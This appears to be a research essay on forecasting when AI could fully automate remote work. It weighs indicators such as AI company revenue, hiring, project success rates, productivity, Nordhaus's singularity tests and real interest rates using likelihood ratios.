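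## Which indicators could tell the views apart

An observation helps us choose between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. For example, 1% growth in US total factor productivity next year wouldn't help, because it is likely whether full automation arrives in 2030 or 2050.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move us. It is the probability of the observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other view is true. We multiply it by the odds we started with:

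new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that AI revenue has a 60% chance of tripling again within a year if full automation is near, and a 20% chance if it is far off. If revenue triples, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that automation was near, which is odds of 1 to 4, should then move to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. If revenue doesn't triple, the ratio is 40/80, or a half, and they should move to odds of 1 to 8, or 11%.

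The 0.6 is an average across different reasons for expecting automation soon. The next table splits the 20% equally among three versions of the near view, again with invented probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability that revenue triples | After it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far off | 80% | 0.2 | 57% |
| Near but slowly adopted | 6.7% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Near, with late value | 6.7% | 0.4 | 10% |
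| Near and visible in revenue | 6.7% | 0.9 | 21% |

The observation lowers the probability that full automation is far off, and most of that probability moves to the last hypothesis. It changes the estimate much less for someone who thinks the value will come late.

We can multiply the ratios for two observations only if one doesn't already make the other likely. If Anthropic's revenue triples and NVIDIA's sales double, counting each in full would exaggerate the evidence, because both mostly reflect the same spending on AI.

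### What each hypothesis predicts

Here "near" means full automation of remote work is less than about five years away, and "far off" means more than ten. The predictions are for the next two or three years. They are rough, and people who hold these views might change some of them.

| Indicator | Far off | Near but slowly adopted | Near, with late value | Near and visible in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
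| Revenue growth at higher levels | Drops well below doubling | Stays fast, limited by customers' preparations | Slows, then jumps near the end | Keeps tripling |
| Revenue outside coding | Stays small | Rises slowly | Stays small until near the end | Overtakes coding |
| Human hours per unit of AI output | Fall, then level off | Fall close to zero for the best users | Level off, then collapse | Fall steadily for most users |
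| AI companies' hiring for automatable work | Continues | Stops well before other firms' hiring | Continues until near the end | Slows soon |
| Success on whole projects | Levels off below an employee's standard | Soon reaches that standard | High on parts, low on wholes, then jumps | Rises along with revenue |
| Pay and vacancies in remote jobs | Follow the business cycle | Follow the business cycle | Pay holds up, then vacancies collapse | Vacancies fall, even for experienced staff |
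| Total factor productivity | Grows about 1% a year | Grows about 1% a year | Grows about 1% a year | Heads towards 2% a year |

Some of these indicators would move years before others, and nobody regularly publishes two of the most useful ones.

| Indicator | When it would move | Who publishes it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth at higher levels | Within a quarter or two | Anthropic; the press for OpenAI; Epoch AI collects both | Price changes, or chips moved from research to customers |
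| Revenue outside coding | Within about a year | Nobody regularly; Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude | Programmers and office staff buy the same products |
| Human hours per unit of AI output | Within months at AI companies | Nobody regularly; OpenAI has published some figures | Staff check less carefully, or give AI only the easy work |
| AI companies' hiring | Before other firms' hiring | Company filings for headcount, job advertisements for roles | Fast growth prolongs hiring, and a cash shortage stops it |
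| Success on whole projects | With each major model release | Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI | Narrow choice of projects, or very expensive attempts |
| Pay and vacancies in remote jobs | Vacancies within months, pay later | Stanford, from ADP payrolls; Indeed and the BLS for vacancies | Interest rates, the spread of remote work |
| Total factor productivity | Years after firms reorganise | The BLS and the San Francisco Fed | Revisions, recessions, unmeasured investment |

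Revenue growth is more informative when revenue is already large. A company earning $1 billion can triple its sales with one good product, but to triple theirs, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to go from a run rate of $131 billion in October 2026 to about $390 billion by October 2027. You and Bye regard every further quarter of such growth as important evidence. They describe another tripling as "one down, five left to go" before revenue reaches the size of the world economy.

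Even that might be weak evidence about work other than programming. If the world has 30 million programmers who earn $40,000 on average, which is a guess, their wages total $1.2 trillion. The two companies' revenue could then grow ninefold from coding alone. Figures for revenue outside coding would therefore be very useful, and Anthropic could probably estimate them from its existing data on how customers use Claude.

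AI's success on whole projects and AI companies' own hiring are the best indicators for telling slow adoption from missing abilities, because adoption lags barely affect them. For hiring, the kinds of jobs matter as well as the headcount. Anthropic hiring 2,000 people to build data centres and negotiate with governments would be weak evidence of missing abilities, but if it is still advertising for bookkeepers and junior programmers in 2028, AI probably can't do those jobs for less than a person's salary.

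Human hours per unit of AI output would show whether people are becoming unnecessary or only faster. Suppose an insurance claim once took an employee an hour and now takes ten minutes with AI. If the time falls to five minutes and then to one, the insurer will soon need hardly anyone to handle claims. If it stays at ten minutes for three years, some part of the job is hard to automate. But the hours can also fall because people check less of the work, as they did at the software company He and colleagues studied.

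The late-value hypothesis is the hardest to distinguish from the view that full automation is far off, because both predict nearly the same figures until shortly before full automation. The pattern of AI's failures might help distinguish them. If AI fails at the same few steps in every job, such as checking a drawing by eye, one advance could make many jobs fully automatable at once. If it fails at different steps in each job, developers have more left to do. Economic data can't show which pattern holds, so someone would have to examine the failed work.

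### GDP growth and economists' forecasts

GDP growth barely distinguishes between the views, even though it is the figure people most often ask about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, measured how small a difference economists expect. It collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

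In the survey's rapid-progress scenario for 2030, AI outperforms every human software engineer and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do almost any household or factory task. This scenario goes well beyond full automation of remote work. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave 47% to a moderate scenario in which AI can do coding tasks that take a person five days.

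In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected US growth of only 3.3% a year in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.5% when the survey didn't specify how fast AI would progress. AI experts expected 3.7% in 2030 and 5.3% in 2050 in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

We can turn the economists' medians into a likelihood ratio. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, which is a rough assumption, and that the differences follow a normal distribution. If the economy then grows by exactly 3.3%, the ratio in favour of the rapid scenario is:

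exp((3.3 − 2.5)² / (2 × 1.5²)) = 1.15

That would move someone from 20% to 22%. Three such years in a row would give a ratio of only about 1.5.

Total factor productivity growth is a better indicator. In the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts listed by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) are 2% a year in 2030 and 2.5% in 2050, up from about 1% now. If growth typically varies by one point from year to year, a single year at 2% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favor of the 2% forecast over continued 1% growth, and three such years give 4.5. But by the end of those three years, employers would already know whether AI could do the work.

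Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, may be the most useful national figure in the survey. Economists expected it to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 in the rapid scenario. It usually moves by only a few tenths of a point a year, so a fall of 3.5 points would stand out. But the economists attributed only about half of the decline by 2050 to AI, and the population is ageing anyway.

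These ratios depend on whether the economists are right about what very capable AI would do. They were unsure themselves, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario. Those who expected little change pointed to slow adoption, jobs where people remain the bottleneck, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Those who expected the most growth thought AI would bring major scientific breakthroughs. The disagreement among experts came mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less from different beliefs about how capable AI would become.

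Someone who thinks such AI would bring growth of 20% a year will get a much larger ratio from the same data. She could treat ordinary growth in 2031 as nearly conclusive evidence that the rapid scenario hadn't happened, but she could still infer little from it about 2035.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposes looking for the conditions that would produce explosive growth. He defines the singularity as the point at which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply, and dates its start to when growth passes 20% a year.

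The main condition is that computers and software, which he calls information capital, can easily take the place of labour. In technical terms, the elasticity of substitution between them has to be above 1. Below 1, labour becomes a weak link and cheap computing eventually stops mattering. Above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and growth approaches:

growth in output = h + s × (output / capital)

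Here h is how fast information capital improves each year, and s is the share of output invested. Better machines produce more output per unit of capital, so the last term keeps rising and growth has no upper limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, with h at 10% and an elasticity of 1.25, this takes about 70 years.

He derived six tests from the theory and applied them to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, now updates some of them every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*.

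| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because it could move either way |
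| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Weakly positive | Mild on two measures, strong on another |
| Official statistics are missing fast productivity growth | Negative | Dropped, because nobody publishes regular data |

Nordhaus extended the trends behind the two positive results. Capital's share of income was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and in his simulation growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%. At that pace, the share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach the required level. In the final version of the paper, published in 2021, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

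Stanford has added other indicators, such as electricity generation and real interest rates, for a total of 12. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence, six as neutral and none as evidence against it. The researchers still saw "no decisive evidence".

Six of Stanford's 12 indicators are rated at least mild, which is less impressive than it looks. An indicator gets that rating when it is in the top 20% of outcomes expected from past data, so two or three would get there by chance if the indicators were independent. But several of them measure similar things, and the method assumes that each indicator's old trend stopped in 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually get a strong rating. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing trends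 that began long before chatbots.

One of the additions is more closely connected to full automation. Stanford calculates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital and how much goes to workers, across the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be building machines with no human labour. The share is flat or falling slightly, which is reasonable evidence that factories are nowhere near running without workers, but AI could do all remote work before that changed.

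An example from Nordhaus shows why such tests may give little warning. When a plane goes from two pilots to one, output per pilot doubles, and when it goes from one to none, output per pilot becomes infinite. An economist extending the trend in pilots' pay would see nothing unusual before the last pilot left. The tests would detect explosive growth once it was under way, but before then they give almost the same readings for "far off" and "near, with late value".

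### Real interest rates

Statistics describe the past, so another proposal is to look at what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill them in ten years also have less reason to save. Either way borrowers have to offer more interest to attract the savings that remain. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise them and extinction would make them worthless. Economists write the argument as:

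real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

The term γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1% and a γ of 1, the rate is about 3% if people expect 2% growth and about 31% if they are certain of 30% growth.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

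Rates have since risen a good deal. The best measure is the yield on inflation-protected US government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. On 23 November 2026 the 30-year real yield was 3.19% and the ten-year yield was 2.78%, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). A few days before, the government had sold ten-year bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. The yield at the July 2026 auction was 2.438%, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). Stanford's tracker classed real interest rates as neutral in an earlier copy and as mild evidence in July.

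The rise in real yields has other, more ordinary explanations. US inflation was 3.8% in October, and investors were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate in December. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), and the outlook for the distant future is unlikely to have changed that much in ten days. Heavy US borrowing and the AI boom could also raise rates abroad, because money moves between countries. This weakens Haver Analytics' argument that they aren't the whole cause because the pattern appears in other countries too.

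AI may also be raising interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center), Halperin said that companies borrowing to build data centres were probably already pushing rates up, and mentioned that Meta had issued a bond of about $27 billion.

The 30-year real yield was 2.75% when Halperin checked it that morning, which he said was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks it rules out only a confident belief in something like 30% growth within the next decade or two. He said a rise in growth to 5% would be astounding but still hard to detect from interest rates. He also thinks AI companies' revenue could keep growing very fast over the next five years without economic growth reaching 30%, though he considers such a speed-up quite possible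 in the longer run.

A simple calculation shows how limited the test is. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that AI will make everyone very rich, or kill everyone, within 30 years. A bond that pays $100 at the end of that time is worth almost nothing to them in those cases, so its price falls by a fraction p. Its yield then rises by −ln(1 − p)/30:

| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
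|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

If the 30-year yield would be 2% without the prospect of transformative AI, a yield of 3.19% is consistent with investors giving it about a 30% chance. If inflation and the Federal Reserve account for the rise, that chance could be close to zero. So current rates are strong evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but they don't show much about whether investors give it a 5% or a 30% chance.

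Full automation of remote work might also fall well short of "transformative" in this sense. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with their preferred σ, AI that did all cognitive work would raise GDP by about 19%. Even if investors were certain that this would happen within 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points with γ at 1. Low interest rates are therefore compatible with "near, with late value".

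Other economists dispute the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if people expect AI to invent expensive treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers an economy where AI takes over workers' income and each household's share of the proceeds depends on its wealth at the time. He finds that competition for those shares would raise interest rates substantially before the AI arrived, so a high rate might partly reflect that competition.

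The most awkward evidence is that bond yields fell after AI companies released new models. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, and they were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

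The movements were larger than chance would explain in various statistical tests, though 30 dates is a small sample. If none of the falls had reversed, they alone would have lowered some yields by about three percentage points in total. Yields did not fall by nearly that much, so either the falls faded or other forces outweighed them.

Andrews and Farboodi can't tell why yields fell. In the simplest model, the fall would mean that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either. But they also describe models in which yields fall even though investors expect more growth. AI's gains might go to wealthy people who save most of their income and want safe places to put it. Or AI might improve the government's finances, which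 would make its bonds safer.

Economists disagree about which way AI news should move interest rates, so moderate changes in rates have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In other data, Chow and colleagues found that countries with faster expected growth tend to have higher real rates, which gives their view some support. A 30-year yield of 7% or 8% without high inflation would be hard to explain unless investors expected something extraordinary, though they might be wrong.

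### What the disputants would count as evidence

In their early 2025 conversation, Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts by asking when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

This states the disagreement clearly, but it will take a long time to settle it. Suppose Barnett and Erdil each think the chance that ordinary growth ends is the same every year, and Barnett's median is 12.5 years. Barnett would then give a 76% chance that growth stays ordinary for the next five years, and Erdil would give 91%. If growth does stay ordinary until 2030, that evidence would favour Erdil's view by a ratio of 91/76, or only about 1.2.

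Even if an AI system were as good as people at everything and fairly cheap to run, Barnett would be only 70% to 80% sure that economic growth would exceed 30% a year. On his view, slow growth therefore could not fully refute the claim that such a system existed.

Erdil's revenue test would give results much sooner. He has already brought his forecast forward because revenue grew faster than he expected. By his reasoning, he should do so again if OpenAI earns the $105 billion it expects in 2027, because in early 2025 the company didn't expect to reach $100 billion until 2029. But OpenAI may miss its 2027 projection, since it was running behind its targets in late 2026.

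Besiroglu's threshold is higher, at $500 billion, or ten times OpenAI's current run rate. If OpenAI's revenue keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will reach that level in mid-2029. Readers who share Besiroglu's view can therefore test it within three years and watch OpenAI's growth rate in the meantime.

Erdil's other test is whether AI gets better at ordinary, unstructured work as quickly as it got better at mathematics. He pointed out that Claude had read many guides to an old Pokémon game and could explain what a player should do next, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave. He agreed that models were improving at such tasks but saw no clear trend to extrapolate. Barnett suggested a physical version of the test, in which a robot assembles IKEA furniture.

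For remote work, the best system's success rate on the freelance projects was about 16% in July 2026. The trend is only beginning to show, but at the pace so far the rate would pass 50% by the spring of 2027. If it does, and newer tests that include dealing with clients show the same improvement, Erdil's main reason for expecting a long wait will be much weaker. If the rate is still around 20% at the end of 2027 while revenue keeps growing, AI companies will have shown they can earn a lot from systems that can't finish most of the jobs people give them.
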